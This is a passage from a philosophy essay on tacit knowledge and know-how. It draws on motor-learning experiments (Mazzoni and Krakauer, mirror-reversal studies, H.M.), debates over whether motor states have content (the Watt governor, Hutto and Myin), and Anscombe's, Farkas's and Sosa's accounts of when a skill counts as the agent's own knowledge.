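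A state can have one of Stich's two marks without the other. A later essay, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes someone who is aware of the grammatical rule and judges that it holds, but doesn't infer that Chomsky is mistaken. It seems natural to say that she believes the rule and is reasoning badly. The opposite case, in which a state combines freely with others but nobody is aware of it, is harder to judge, and the model that Slocum and colleagues trained isn't quite an example. After training on a false law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

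Evans agreed with Stich that tacit knowledge isn't belief, although he kept the name. Wright explains Evans's reasoning with a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. If we say the rat believes the food is poisonous, we mean only that it avoids the food. A person who believes that something is poisonous can avoid it, keep it from her family, give it to an enemy or take a little every day to build up resistance. What she does depends on what else she believes and wants. Beth's state for *a* is like the rat's because it only helps her understand sentences with *a* in them, and no change in her desires would lead her to use it for anything else.

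Evans also denied that a speaker needs the concepts we use to describe her tacit knowledge. He held that having a concept includes being able to combine it with others. Someone who has the concept of baldness, for example, can think that John is bald, wonder whether Harry is, and hope that she never will be. We describe Beth's state by saying that *a* stands for John, but being in that state doesn't enable her to think about what it is for a word to stand for someone. Small children can speak without having considered this. Evans concluded that tacit knowledge is "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs".

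John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge has few uses too, such as knowing the plot of *Bleak House*. Wright replies that what someone does with this knowledge still varies with her other beliefs and desires. She might, for example, lie about the ending to a friend who hasn't finished the book. *Knowledge of Meaning* (Weiss 2004) goes further, arguing that speakers have genuine knowledge of what words mean, even if they can't articulate it. That claim is more plausible for "*a* stands for John", which most speakers would accept if someone stated it to them, than for a complicated rule of grammar.

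Davies uses tacit knowledge to explain what causes a performance. He doesn't try to turn it into belief, and accepts that it typically doesn't require the concepts that belief requires. Budding likewise sets aside whether it is knowledge in any stronger sense. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that the name is misleading, because a state with no connection to reasons or justification isn't any form of knowledge.

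The controller with four weights suggests that this is right. We can describe the third number in its input as the angle of the pole. That number is positive whenever the pole leans right, so all the inputs in which it does share a physical property. A single weight, 19, affects every response to the angle, and setting it to zero changes all those responses together. The controller therefore seems to meet Davies's three conditions for a simple rule about leaning poles. If that is enough for knowledge, then even very simple systems can have it.

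But the test still separates cases that look the same from outside, and it would work on people whose skill has nothing to do with language. Suppose a fielder practises in virtual reality with weaker gravity, but only with balls thrown from 20 metres, until she catches them reliably. Then she faces balls from 40 metres. If she has a separate disposition for each kind of throw, she will run to the wrong place and have to learn again. If practice has changed one state behind all her catches, she should do well at once, whatever she says about how she uses her eyes. Success would show that her skill has an internal structure rather than being a collection of separate dispositions. It wouldn't show that the state is *about* gravity, because she might only have picked up a general tendency to run further back.

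## Motor control with and without representations

A single state may guide all of a fielder's catches without representing anything. Motor science, the study of how the brain controls movement, explains skilled movement partly by predictions, which are better candidates for representations because they can be wrong.

When you reach for a cup, your brain sends a command to your muscles. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a forward model in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, predicts what you will sense as a result, such as your fingers touching the handle. (An inverse model works from a desired result to a command.) Signals from your muscles, joints and eyes arrive later. The brain compares them with the prediction and uses the difference, called the sensory prediction error, to correct its models.

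The delay matters when you move quickly. If sensory signals take a tenth of a second to arrive and your hand is moving at one metre a second, it is 10 cm past where you sense it to be. A prediction based on the motor command doesn't have to wait for those signals.

### Estimating where the hand is

Suppose the forward model predicts that your hand has moved 10 cm, while your senses indicate 14 cm. Both estimates are somewhat unreliable, which we can measure by their variance, the average squared error. Let the variance be 4 for the prediction and 12 for the senses, so the prediction is more reliable.

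The best estimate lies between them, but closer to the prediction. It starts from the prediction and moves part of the way towards the senses. If the two errors are independent, the right fraction is the prediction's variance divided by the total:

4 / (4 + 12) = 1/4

The estimate is therefore

10 + ¼ × (14 − 10) = 11 cm

To see why a quarter is best, call the fraction *k*. The variance of the estimate is (1 − *k*)² × 4 + *k*² × 12, which gives these results:

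| Weight on the senses | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm | 4 |
| 1/4 | 11 cm | 3 |
| 1/2 | 12 cm | 4 |
| 1 | 14 cm | 12 |

When the senses have a weight of a quarter, the estimate is more reliable than either the prediction or the senses alone. In dim light, the variance of the senses might rise to 36, which would reduce their weight to 4/40 and change the estimate to 10.4 cm.

The predicted position is a candidate for content because it is about something in particular, the position of your hand, and is correct only if your hand is there. The system also revises the prediction when it disagrees with the senses, whereas nothing is revised when a fragile glass survives a fall. But the revision moves the estimate toward what the senses indicate, which may be wrong. If your hand has really moved only 9 cm, an estimate of 11 cm is worse than the original prediction.

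So far, a sceptic could say that the "prediction" is only one signal that combines with another, and that we are the ones who read it as a position. This is harder to argue if a prediction explains behaviour that would otherwise be puzzling.

### Adapting against one's own strategy

Mazzoni and Krakauer (2006), in *An Implicit Plan Overrides an Explicit Strategy during Visuomotor Adaptation*, found such behaviour in a pointing task. Eighteen people, in two groups, moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets arranged in a circle. The experimenters then rotated the cursor's path 45 degrees anticlockwise, so someone who aimed at twelve o'clock saw the cursor go to half past ten.

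After people in one group had missed badly twice, the experimenters told them exactly what was wrong and how to correct for it. To hit the target at twelve o'clock, they should aim at its neighbour at half past one. This worked immediately, but as they continued, the cursor drifted further and further towards the neighbouring target, even though they fully understood the task and had already been able to do it.

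Mazzoni and Krakauer explain the drift with a forward model. When people aimed at half past one, the model predicted that the cursor would go there, but it went to twelve o'clock, as they intended. There was no error in the task, but the prediction was off by 45 degrees. Their motor systems adapted to reduce the prediction error, and this made their aim less accurate.

When the experimenters told people to drop the strategy and aim straight at the target, they missed by an average of 19 degrees instead of 45, so they had already learned to compensate for more than half of the rotation. They also kept missing in the opposite direction after the experimenters switched the rotation off. Using the same strategy with no rotation produced no such aftereffect. In the first 24 movements, people with the strategy adapted about as fast as the group without one.

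In interviews afterwards, everyone who had used the strategy said they were frustrated at getting worse, and nobody knew what was causing it. Shanks and St. John's worry that questions can miss what people know applies less here, because anyone deliberately bringing the cursor closer to the neighbouring target would have understood why it was missing the right one.

Explaining this drift requires a difference between where the cursor went and where something in the person "expected" it to go, even though she wanted and consciously expected it to go elsewhere. A disposition to hit whatever target one wants to hit wouldn't produce the drift.

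### How much of the learning is unconscious

Later experiments measured the two kinds of learning separately. Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry (2014), in *Explicit and Implicit Contributions to Learning in a Sensorimotor Adaptation Task*, surrounded the target with 63 numbered marks and asked people before each reach which number they were aiming at. Nobody told them about the rotation, which was again 45 degrees. The difference between where people said they were aiming and where their hand went gave the unconscious, or implicit, part of the learning.

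After 320 reaches, the implicit part was about 34 degrees for people who had watched the cursor all the way and about 26 degrees for those who had seen only where it ended up. Deliberate aiming made up most of the rest. People's aim jumped around at first as they tried different directions, while the implicit part grew slowly and steadily.

The subtraction assumes that the two parts simply add together, which is disputed. Taylor and colleagues also measured implicit learning by asking people to aim straight at the target with no cursor. The two measures agreed only loosely from person to person.

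Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, found that implicit adaptation levelled off short of full correction even after five days of practice. Deliberate aiming can make up the difference. *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning* (2011) ran the neighbouring-target experiment for longer, and people eventually adjusted their strategy enough to hit the right target again.

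A simple model shows how adaptation can stop early. Suppose that after each reach a person keeps 95% of her adaptation and adds 5% of the remaining prediction error. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, use these figures in a simulation. If she has adapted by *x* degrees to a 45-degree rotation, her next value is

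0.95*x* + 0.05(45 − *x*)

Her adaptation stops changing at 22.5 degrees, where she loses and gains 1.125 degrees on every reach. In the same model, doubling the rotation would double the adaptation, but *Perceptual error based on Bayesian cue combination drives implicit motor adaptation* reports that adaptation levels off over a wide range of larger rotations. It proposes that the error driving adaptation depends on a combined estimate of the hand's position, much like the 11 cm in the example above.

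Wang and colleagues argue that implicit learning itself has two parts. One recalibrates how the body carries out a chosen movement, and the other, which they call implicit aiming, affects which movement the person chooses. To isolate implicit aiming, they showed the cursor 1.5 seconds late, which almost eliminates recalibration, and introduced the rotation gradually. They then told people to reach straight for the target, but the reaches were still off by 10 to 14 degrees.

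People's beliefs about the error affected their reaches. Another group was told in advance that the experimenters would rotate the cursor, and their reaches were off by about 6 degrees less. A third group was told only that people's sense of where their hand is tends to drift, and their reaches were off by about 9 degrees more. All the groups saw the same rotation. So an unconscious part of a skill can still respond to what someone has been told, which makes it a little more like a belief than the states Stich called subdoxastic.

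### Whether a forward model does the learning

Errors may drive adaptation by changing the policy directly rather than by improving a forward model. The policy here is whatever turns a goal into a command. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2020), in *Implicit adaptation is driven by direct policy updates rather than forward-model-based learning*, tested the two possibilities with a mirror-reversed cursor.

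If you reach for a target straight ahead and your hand strays 2 degrees to the right, a mirror-reversed cursor strays to the left. Normally you would correct a leftward error by moving your hand further right, but here that sends the cursor even further left. If you were learning a forward model, you would learn that moving your hand right sends the cursor left, and could use this to choose a better command. If errors change your policy directly, you will keep making the normal correction and get worse. Hadjiosif and colleagues found that people behaved as if their policy was changing directly.

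Wang and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal*, confirmed that the correction goes the wrong way. They had 13 people reach for targets while the cursor always went to the target's mirror image. The participants knew they couldn't control the cursor's direction and had been told to ignore it. They still adapted in the wrong direction, and the effect was only moderately weaker after three days.

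This weakens Mazzoni and Krakauer's explanation, but the system must still compare the cursor's position with an expected position to detect an error. In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation* (Szarka, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people "reached" by pushing on a handle that didn't move. They adapted even though their hands stayed still, which suggests that the comparison uses a prediction based on the motor command. The brain may therefore use a forward model to detect errors but learn in some way other than correcting that model.

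### H.M. and the memory systems

Intellectualists say know-how is knowledge of a fact, so they have to explain how someone can improve a skill without remembering any facts about it. In 1953 surgeons removed the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of H.M.'s brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of facts or events.

The psychologist Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He got better over three days, though each day he had no memory of having done it before and the task didn't even feel familiar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument that philosophers have built on such cases:

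1. The brain has separate systems for procedural memory, which holds skills, and declarative memory, which holds facts and events.
2. Motor know-how belongs entirely to the procedural system.
3. Knowledge of facts belongs entirely to the declarative system.
4. Therefore some know-how doesn't require knowledge of facts.

*On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) offers counterexamples to Stanley and Williamson's intellectualism. *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How* (Stephens and Felix, 2020) quotes the philosopher Michael Devitt, who says psychologists picture procedural knowledge as "embodied, probably unrepresented rules". If Devitt is right, Bzdak's argument also counts against motor skill having any content. But the separation of the declarative and procedural systems doesn't show this by itself, since the procedural system might have its own representations.

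Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, reject the second premise. They point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the task, so he knew what to do while he was doing it, even though he forgot the instructions later. Other amnesic patients learned to use unfamiliar tools, but only when the researchers explained the tools again each day. Nobody would call someone a skilled tennis player if she had to be told before every match what a racket is for.

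Stanley and Krakauer think a skill combines knowledge of what to do with "motor acuity", which makes movements smoother and less variable. H.M. improved his motor acuity, which they don't regard as knowledge and compare to getting better at seeing which way a line tilts. They also deny that knowledge of facts has to be declarative in the psychologists' sense, which requires being able to put it into words. As Wittgenstein noted, someone may know how a clarinet sounds without being able to say.

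The reply shows that H.M. isn't a pure example of skill without knowledge of facts. But the instructions told him what the task was, which was the same on the third day as on the first, so they can't explain why he had improved. Ryle could agree that you need to know you are supposed to trace a star and still say that the know-how lies in the improvement.

Newer evidence suggests that facts play a larger part in the task itself. In *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, Tsay, Kim and colleagues (2024) attribute over 90% of the learning in mirror-reversal tasks to deliberate strategies, based on people's reports of where they are aiming. They suggest that H.M. may have worked out strategies within each session and then forgotten them. This fits the finding that implicit adaptation to a mirror goes in the wrong direction. However, the 90% figure comes from other people, and a strategy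 H.M. had forgotten can't explain the improvement he carried over to the next day.

Amnesia seems to impair motor learning. McDougle, Wilterson and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Role of the Medial Temporal Lobe in Motor Learning*, note that the amnesic patient H.M. did markedly worse than comparable people on every motor task except repetitive finger tapping. They also tested another amnesic patient, L.S.J., who improved at some tasks but generally did worse than others her age. She completely failed to learn which keys moved a helicopter when the arrangement was arbitrary.

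L.S.J. even had trouble remembering that she was supposed to move one coloured circle onto another. The researchers solved this by turning the circles into an aeroplane and a runway, because she had been a keen amateur pilot. Like H.M.'s instructions, this suggests that a learner needs to keep the goal in mind, but it doesn't show that the whole skill consists of facts.

### What motor representations contribute

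If a skill involves both knowledge of facts and motor acuity, the next question is how the two fit together. Philosophers who accept that the motor system has representations disagree about whether those representations are part of know-how.

Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia argue that motor representations concern outcomes, such as grasping a cup, and not just muscle movements. Supporting evidence comes from experiments in which monkeys learned to pick up food with ordinary pliers, which close when you squeeze, and with reversed pliers, which close when you let go. Some neurons responded to the grasping and not to the movement of the hand. An intention to grasp the cup represents the same outcome as the motor representation, but presumably in a different format, as directions to a house differ from a map. The interface problem, as Butterfill and Sinigaglia call it, is to explain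 how the two match. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie suggest that connecting them requires special concepts of actions the person can perform.

Neil Levy argues that such concepts aren't enough. A pianist's motor system has to set the force and timing of each finger far more finely than she can think about them. If the representations that do this are nonconceptual, meaning that someone can have them without the concepts needed to describe what they represent, an account of know-how that mentions only concepts will leave out much of the skill. Ellen Fridland raises a related objection, that Stanley and Williamson's account has no place for motor control. She thinks this control is too responsive to what an agent is trying to do to be a mere reflex that carries out the agent's knowledge.

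Intellectualists have two ways to answer. Yuri Cath says that know-how may require motor representations without including them, much as knowing history requires a working brain. Pavese gives them a larger role. She had already argued that knowing how to do something requires thinking about it in a practical way, and now holds that motor representations are themselves practical but nonconceptual. They divide a movement into operations the body can carry out, but the person doesn't need concepts of those operations. Similarly, we can see many more shades of red than we have concepts for.

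Pavese's proposal explains why people often can't describe their skills. But Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment is awkward for any view that makes knowledge of the right fact central. People knew a correct way to hit the target and had used it successfully. They never forgot it, but their performance got worse because their motor system changed. If that change reduced their know-how, then know-how depends on more than remembering the fact. Cath can say that they lost something they needed for know-how, and Pavese can say that their practical grasp of the fact changed. On either reply, the motor system contributes something that knowing the fact doesn't guarantee.

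### Dreyfus and Searle on coping without representations

Hubert Dreyfus thought that philosophers on both sides assumed too much goes on in the expert's head. In a passage that Stanley and Krakauer quote, he says that "rules are like training wheels". A beginner may need them, but it would be absurd to think that they are still there, invisible, once you can ride a bicycle. Experts have seen so many situations that they can see at once what to do.

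Dreyfus called this absorbed coping. Someone looking at a large painting steps back until it looks right, guided by a feeling of tension when she is too close, and she needn't have any idea of the right distance in advance. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard about once a second. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master, so he could hardly have been deliberating over his moves.

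Stanley and Krakauer object that, on this view, an expert tennis player would be like H.M. at his mirror. Experts use what they know all the time. A player may switch from a groundstroke to a drop shot after noticing where her opponent is standing, and the high jumpers who adopted the Fosbury flop had to learn a new way to jump. Dreyfus could reply that experts see such opportunities without deciding to take them, but that reply is less plausible for someone who sets out to learn a new technique.

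His argument about representations also depends heavily on how skill feels to the person exercising it. The people in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment were unaware that they were adapting, so not noticing a representation is poor evidence that there isn't one. Absorbed coping is good evidence for the weaker conclusion that experts don't *consult* rules or plans.

In 1983 John Searle reached a similar view with a different argument. Suppose someone tells you to cut the grass and you stab it with a knife, or tells you to cut the cake and you run over it with a lawnmower. You have misunderstood, although "cut" has its usual meaning in both orders. More instructions wouldn't help unless you already knew how to take them. Searle concluded that representations work only against a Background of abilities that are not themselves representations. He thought a skier who has mastered "bend your knees"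 no longer needs the instruction, even unconsciously, because her body has taken over.

Searle's argument resembles Ryle's regress and has a similar limit. It shows that using one representation can't always require interpreting another. But a forward model's prediction affects movement without anyone interpreting it, so the Background could be full of states that are right or wrong about the body. Searle would deny that these states are mental, because he later argued that a mental state must be one we could in principle become conscious of. If he is right, the prediction isn't a thought about the hand, but that doesn't settle whether it can be wrong about where the hand is.

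### The steam-engine governor

Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that a device can control something very well without representing anything. His example is the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines at a constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. We could instead design a governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how much to change the steam and adjusts the valve.

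At a steady speed, the angle *θ* between each arm and the spindle is given by

cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*ω²)

where *l* is the length of the arm, *ω* is the turning speed in radians per second and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the arms are 0.4 metres long and we take *g* as 10 m/s², the angle is about 45 degrees at 57 turns a minute and 59 degrees at 67 turns.

Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the engine's speed, because the two match only when the engine is running steadily. When the speed changes, the arms take time to catch up, and meanwhile their movement is already changing the speed. The arms and the engine continually affect each other, and equations can describe this completely without using the idea of representation. He suggested that much of cognition might work the same way.

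William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the speed, because the valve can't respond to speed directly. The arms carry information about the speed in a form the valve can use, which is why Watt put them there. On this view, the arms briefly misrepresent the speed during the lag, so the lag doesn't count against representation.

Bechtel's reply is plausible, but it implies that even very simple systems have representations. The pole-balancing controller with four weights would represent the angle of the pole, and a thermostat would represent the temperature. People who ask whether human skill has content probably mean something more than this.

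The forward model also lets a person's motor system detect when her movements have unexpected results and change in response. On Bechtel's account, the governor's states can be wrong too, but nothing in the governor can detect or correct the error. If a bent linkage keeps the arms too low, the engine will run too fast until someone repairs the linkage.

### Hutto and Myin's objection

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin (2013) argue that something in a brain doesn't have content just because it varies with the position of a hand. They compare it to the rings in a tree, which vary in number with the tree's age but can't be true or false. They call the difficulty of getting from such regularities to content the Hard Problem of Content.

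One reply is that brain states, unlike tree rings, have a function. Frogs evolved to snap at flies, so a signal that makes a frog snap at a pellet is a mistake. Hutto and Myin agree that the frog's behaviour is directed at flies, but not that anything in the frog describes them *as* flies. Natural selection would have favoured the same signal whether it meant "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". They think content arises only with language and other shared practices in which people can hold one another to standards of truth.

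The same uncertainty applies to the forward model, whose prediction might be about the hand, the cursor or just the signals from the eyes. When an experimenter rotates the cursor, a prediction about the hand could be correct while a prediction about the cursor is wrong. Hutto and Myin can say that what we call an "error" is only a mismatch between two signals, and that the system changed until the mismatch was smaller.

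Wang and Taylor's study makes Hutto and Myin's position harder to maintain. Participants adapted to a cursor that they knew had nothing to do with the direction of their reach. A good explanation is that their motor systems mistook the cursor for information about where their hand was going. Without appealing to content, we can still say that cursors near a moving hand trigger this kind of change, but we must separately explain why the change would be useful if the cursor really did show the hand. Hutto and Myin might accept this, since they can explain that usefulness through evolution and learning. Content is therefore useful for explaining adaptation, but this does not prove that there is any.

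### Acting on what is absent

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio pointed out in 1994 that the governor has an unusually easy task, because the engine's speed is always there to move its arms. People can also act on things that aren't present. You can reach for a glass you saw before the lights went out, or pack for the weather you expect in another country. Neither the glass nor the weather is affecting your senses, so it seems that something in you has to stand in for them.

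Jan Degenaar and Myin disagree, arguing that your past dealings with something can change how you act now without leaving a representation of it. This is plausible for simple cases. Someone who has often reached for the light switch in her own bedroom may have only a habit of moving her arm that way. But suppose she sees a glass once in an unfamiliar room, then walks round a table in the dark to reach it from the other side. She has never made that movement before. Her route depends on where she saw the glass, so if someone has moved it, she will go to the wrong place. Her route is difficult to explain without a state that locates the glass, correctly or incorrectly.

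The case for representational content is therefore strongest for skills that involve delay, memory or planning. Examples include a goalkeeper who has to dive before she can see where the ball will end up, a pianist preparing for a jump to the far end of the keyboard, a chess player considering a position that isn't on the board, and a batter who looks to where he expects the ball to be. None of these people needs to be able to say what they are predicting.

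The sceptic has a better case when the thing being controlled keeps affecting the senses and small corrections are enough. Standing upright, following a painted line and riding slowly along a straight road may be examples. A forward model might still help, because the senses are slow, but a simpler system could also cope. We can't tell from good performance alone which kind a person has. Catching a ball could work either way. A fielder who only keeps her gaze rising in the right way can respond to the ball from moment to moment, without representing where it will land. If Aguado and López-Moliner are right that she predicts the landing place, she is acting on something that hasn't happened yet, and she can be wrong about it.

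## When a skill belongs to the agent and counts as knowledge

Suppose a fielder's brain predicts where the ball will land. The prediction can be wrong, so it seems to have content. But it doesn't follow that the fielder herself has predicted anything. Philosophers call a state or process personal if it belongs to the person as a whole, and subpersonal if it belongs only to a part of her or a process inside her. Daniel Dennett introduced these terms in 1969.

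Digestion is clearly subpersonal. Hannah's stomach and intestines digest her lunch, though we may say that she is digesting it, and having excellent digestion doesn't make her excellent at digesting. Löwenstein quotes Michael Adams's remark that people get better at cycling by repeatedly doing it on purpose, whereas nobody gets better at digesting that way.

Early vision, the processing that works out edges and distances before we recognise what we are looking at, is subpersonal too, but unlike digestion it can get things wrong. In a 3D cinema, it registers depth that isn't there, but the viewer needn't share the mistake because she knows there is only a screen. Practice improves some early vision, such as seeing which way a line tilts, so improvement with practice doesn't prove that a process is personal.

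A tennis serve is something the player does. She chooses where to aim, and if her toss drifts behind her head, she can let the ball drop and start again. But much of what produces the serve is subpersonal, including the predictions that help time her movements. We need to know how these states have to be connected to the player for the skill to be hers.

### Four conditions for owning a skill

A skill might belong to an agent because she uses it to do things on purpose, can control and correct it, can use it for other projects, or is aware of it. These conditions give different results for an ant that treats itself for a fungus, an eighteen-month-old who grasps the structure of noun phrases, a tennis player serving, and a pianist who plays a waltz while sleepwalking.

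| Condition | Ant | Infant | Tennis player | Sleepwalking pianist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used on purpose | Only if ants have purposes | No | Yes | When awake |
| Controlled and corrected by the agent | Unclear | Hardly | Yes | When awake |
| Available to other projects | Apparently not | Only in using language | Yes | When awake |
| Agent is aware of it | Unknown | No | Of serving, not of every movement | When awake |

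The infant may look for the red ball on purpose, but she doesn't deliberately work out how the words "the red ball" fit together. Her understanding of the phrase is therefore more like early vision than like a serve, which a player makes on purpose.

Having a skill is different from using it on purpose on a particular occasion, as the example of a sleepwalker shows. In a passage quoted in De Anza College's teaching slides, Ryle says that a sleepwalker could do "mechanically" anything a skilled person does on one occasion. A pianist who plays a waltz in her sleep probably isn't playing it on purpose, but she plays it on purpose every day, so the skill is still hers. If she could play only in her sleep, it would be much less clear that *she* knew how.

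Farkas requires the agent to be trying to do something, and Setiya's account of know-how as a disposition to act on an intention has a similar requirement. That works well for adults but is hard to apply to the ant, because we would first have to find out whether it is trying to get well or simply eats different things when infected.

Control and correction are easier to test. We could move the ant's remedy or weaken it and see whether the ant adjusts. But the condition requires the *agent* to do the correcting. In Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment, people's motor systems corrected an error that the people themselves didn't want corrected, and their aim got worse. Something in them controlled their reaching, but that control didn't belong to them as agents. So we need some idea of what belongs to the agent before we can apply the condition.

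Löwenstein answers that the correction has to come from an understanding of what the activity requires. In his view, a pocket calculator that double-checks its results still doesn't know how to calculate. *Intentional action and knowledge-centered theories of control* argues instead that control can exclude luck without requiring knowledge of facts or know-how. If that is right, we might be able to explain ownership of a skill in terms of control without already assuming that the agent knows something, but we would still have to explain what makes the control the agent's own.

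Availability to other projects seems to me the most useful of the four conditions. The tennis player can use her serve to win a point, to show a pupil what to do, or to let her boss win. The states that Stich called subdoxastic are too isolated to be used this way. We can also test for availability without first deciding who is doing the correcting. Löwenstein discusses a 1996 study by Paul Reber and colleagues in which amnesic patients learned a skill as fast as other people but were severely limited in applying it to a new task.

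Availability comes in degrees, and ownership of a skill may too. A child's grasp of language, for example, probably becomes her own gradually.

An agent might need to be aware of *what* she is doing, even if she has no idea how she does it. Requiring her to be aware of her method would be far too demanding, because most skilled people would fail. The catchers studied by Reed and colleagues, for example, didn't know how their gaze moved.

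### Anscombe's knowledge of what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that when people do something on purpose, they know what they are doing without having to observe it. A tennis player knows she is serving without looking at her arm, while a spectator has to watch her to find out.

Anscombe compared an agent's knowledge of what she is doing to a shopping list, because the agent is supposed to make her action fit it. In Anscombe's example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, his mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

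Anscombe called an agent's knowledge of what she is doing, while she is doing it, practical knowledge. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, quotes her as holding that without it, what happens is not the "execution of intentions". Practical knowledge is different from know-how. A tennis player knows how to serve even while she is eating breakfast, but she knows that she is serving only while she is doing it. A beginner may know that she is serving, however badly, without knowing how to serve.

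People who misdescribe their skill seem at first to be a problem for Anscombe. *What we know when we act* (Kearl, 2023) discusses Billy, a competent cyclist who says that to turn right you start by steering right. To demonstrate, he steers left and then turns right, without noticing that he has contradicted himself. He appears to be acting on purpose without knowing what he is doing.

But Billy does know that he is turning right, even though he doesn't know that he is steering left to begin the turn. Anscombe held that we do things on purpose only under certain descriptions. In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter (2022) discuss a version of her principle that requires people to know what they are doing only under the description that makes it intentional. Billy meets this requirement, as do the catchers, who knew that they were running to catch a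 ball.

Kearl's distracted driver is a harder case. He drove home from work on purpose but with his mind on something else, and it seems odd to say that he knew what he was doing. An Anscombian could answer that if a passenger had asked, the driver would have said at once that he was driving home, so he could have known this without attending to it.

Kearl prefers to change the kind of knowledge that acting on purpose requires. He begins with reasoning. Suppose someone knows that it is raining, and that if it is raining the match is off, but doesn't see that the match is off. We can tell her that if both of those things are true then the match is off, but this only gives her another premise, and she may fail to draw the conclusion from all three. So a person who reasons well must have some knowledge that takes her from premises to conclusion without being a further premise. Kearl calls it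 ability-constituting knowledge, and thinks similar knowledge takes us from our reasons to our actions.

This explains the difference between Billy and Al, who has never played darts but enters a competition after two beers. Al hits the bullseye with his first throw and misses all the others. Both men succeed at what they intended, and neither could correctly explain how, but only Billy's success comes from knowledge of this kind. Kearl adds that a person may have this knowledge without having access to it, which makes it look much more like know-how than like the knowledge Anscombe described, which an agent can normally express as soon as asked.

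Shepherd and Carter reject the principle that anyone who does something on purpose knows that she is doing it. Kearl describes such challenges as relying on people who succeed too rarely to have this knowledge. Suppose a tennis player aims at the far corner of the service box and hits it one time in five. When she succeeds, she seems to have hit the corner on purpose, but she can't know as she swings that she is hitting it. Kirley likewise argues that a success can surprise the agent and still come from know-how.

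The tennis player still knows that she is serving and that she is trying for the corner. So these cases count against requiring her to know that she is succeeding, but not against requiring her to know something about what she is doing. That weaker requirement is plausible for adults but less helpful with ants and infants, who can't tell us what they are doing.

### Demanding and liberal concepts of knowledge

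Even if a skill belongs to an agent, it may not count as knowledge. Farkas starts from Aristotle's idea that only humans have a certain kind of knowledge. She therefore counts a reliable ability as practical knowledge only if the agent acquired or improved it by reflecting on what they were trying to achieve and how to achieve it.

Most people learn to swim by paying attention to their bodies and practising with a goal in mind. A beaver doesn't learn this way, so on Farkas's account it can swim but has no practical knowledge of swimming. A circus bear has no practical knowledge of cycling for the same reason. Ordinary people also have no practical knowledge of how to raise a finger. Farkas knows something about how her body does it, but she was already very good at it before she gave it any thought. The attention doesn't have to continue once a skill is learned, so an experienced swimmer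 can think about something else.

On Farkas's account, whether a skill counts as practical knowledge depends heavily on its history. Twins might swim equally well, adjust equally well to rough water and be equally good at teaching others, though one took lessons and the other picked it up as a baby and never thought about it. If the second twin's thinking has never improved her swimming, only the first has practical knowledge. Farkas wants to identify an achievement that resembles knowledge of facts, and the lessons are part of that achievement. She isn't offering an account of what we ordinarily mean, and I find it hard to accept as one.

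Löwenstein's concept of know-how is also demanding, but depends on what the agent understands now. He thinks that we acquire know-how, concepts and knowledge of facts together, so infants at first have only ability. He would attribute know-how to chimpanzees, and perhaps to ravens and dolphins, but not to earthworms, though he admits that he is relying on intuition. He thinks a robot that learns from experience would have know-how only if its use of information amounted to real understanding, and he leaves open whether it could.

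Sosa distinguishes two grades of knowledge. Someone has animal knowledge if her beliefs respond directly to the facts, for instance through perception or memory, "with little or no benefit of reflection or understanding" (quoted in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Gillies 2024). Reflective knowledge also requires her to understand how she formed the belief and how it fits with the rest of what she knows.

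Sosa compares knowing with archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it is accurate *because* it is adroit. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. An archer who is also good at judging whether the target is too far away or the light too poor has something like reflective knowledge of her own skill.

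Jeremy Fantl has suggested that know-how comes in grades like Sosa's. The beaver could then have animal know-how, and Farkas's swimmer reflective know-how. Löwenstein instead distinguishes ability from know-how, but he thinks the choice between the two approaches is mostly a matter of terminology. However, we can't use Sosa's grades to determine whom a skill belongs to, because his competences include automatic processes in the visual system as well as things people do on purpose.

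In January 2026 the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed a more liberal concept, which covers flexible behaviour guided by information. It includes *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with around 300 neurons, which uses information to decide where to go. *With navigating nematodes, scientists map out how brains implement behaviors* (Orenstein, 2026) describes researchers who recorded a worm's movements and neural activity together as it steered away from unpleasant smells.

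Paul excludes the sphex wasp, whose routine looks intelligent until something interferes with it. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to its burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the check, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again, and it can repeat this dozens of times.

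The comparison is a useful warning against judging animals by how impressive their behaviour looks, since the wasp's routine is much more elaborate than anything the worm does. Paul proposes a separate category for language models. There is some reason for one, because their behaviour is flexible and depends on information, like the worm's, but they acquired it very differently.

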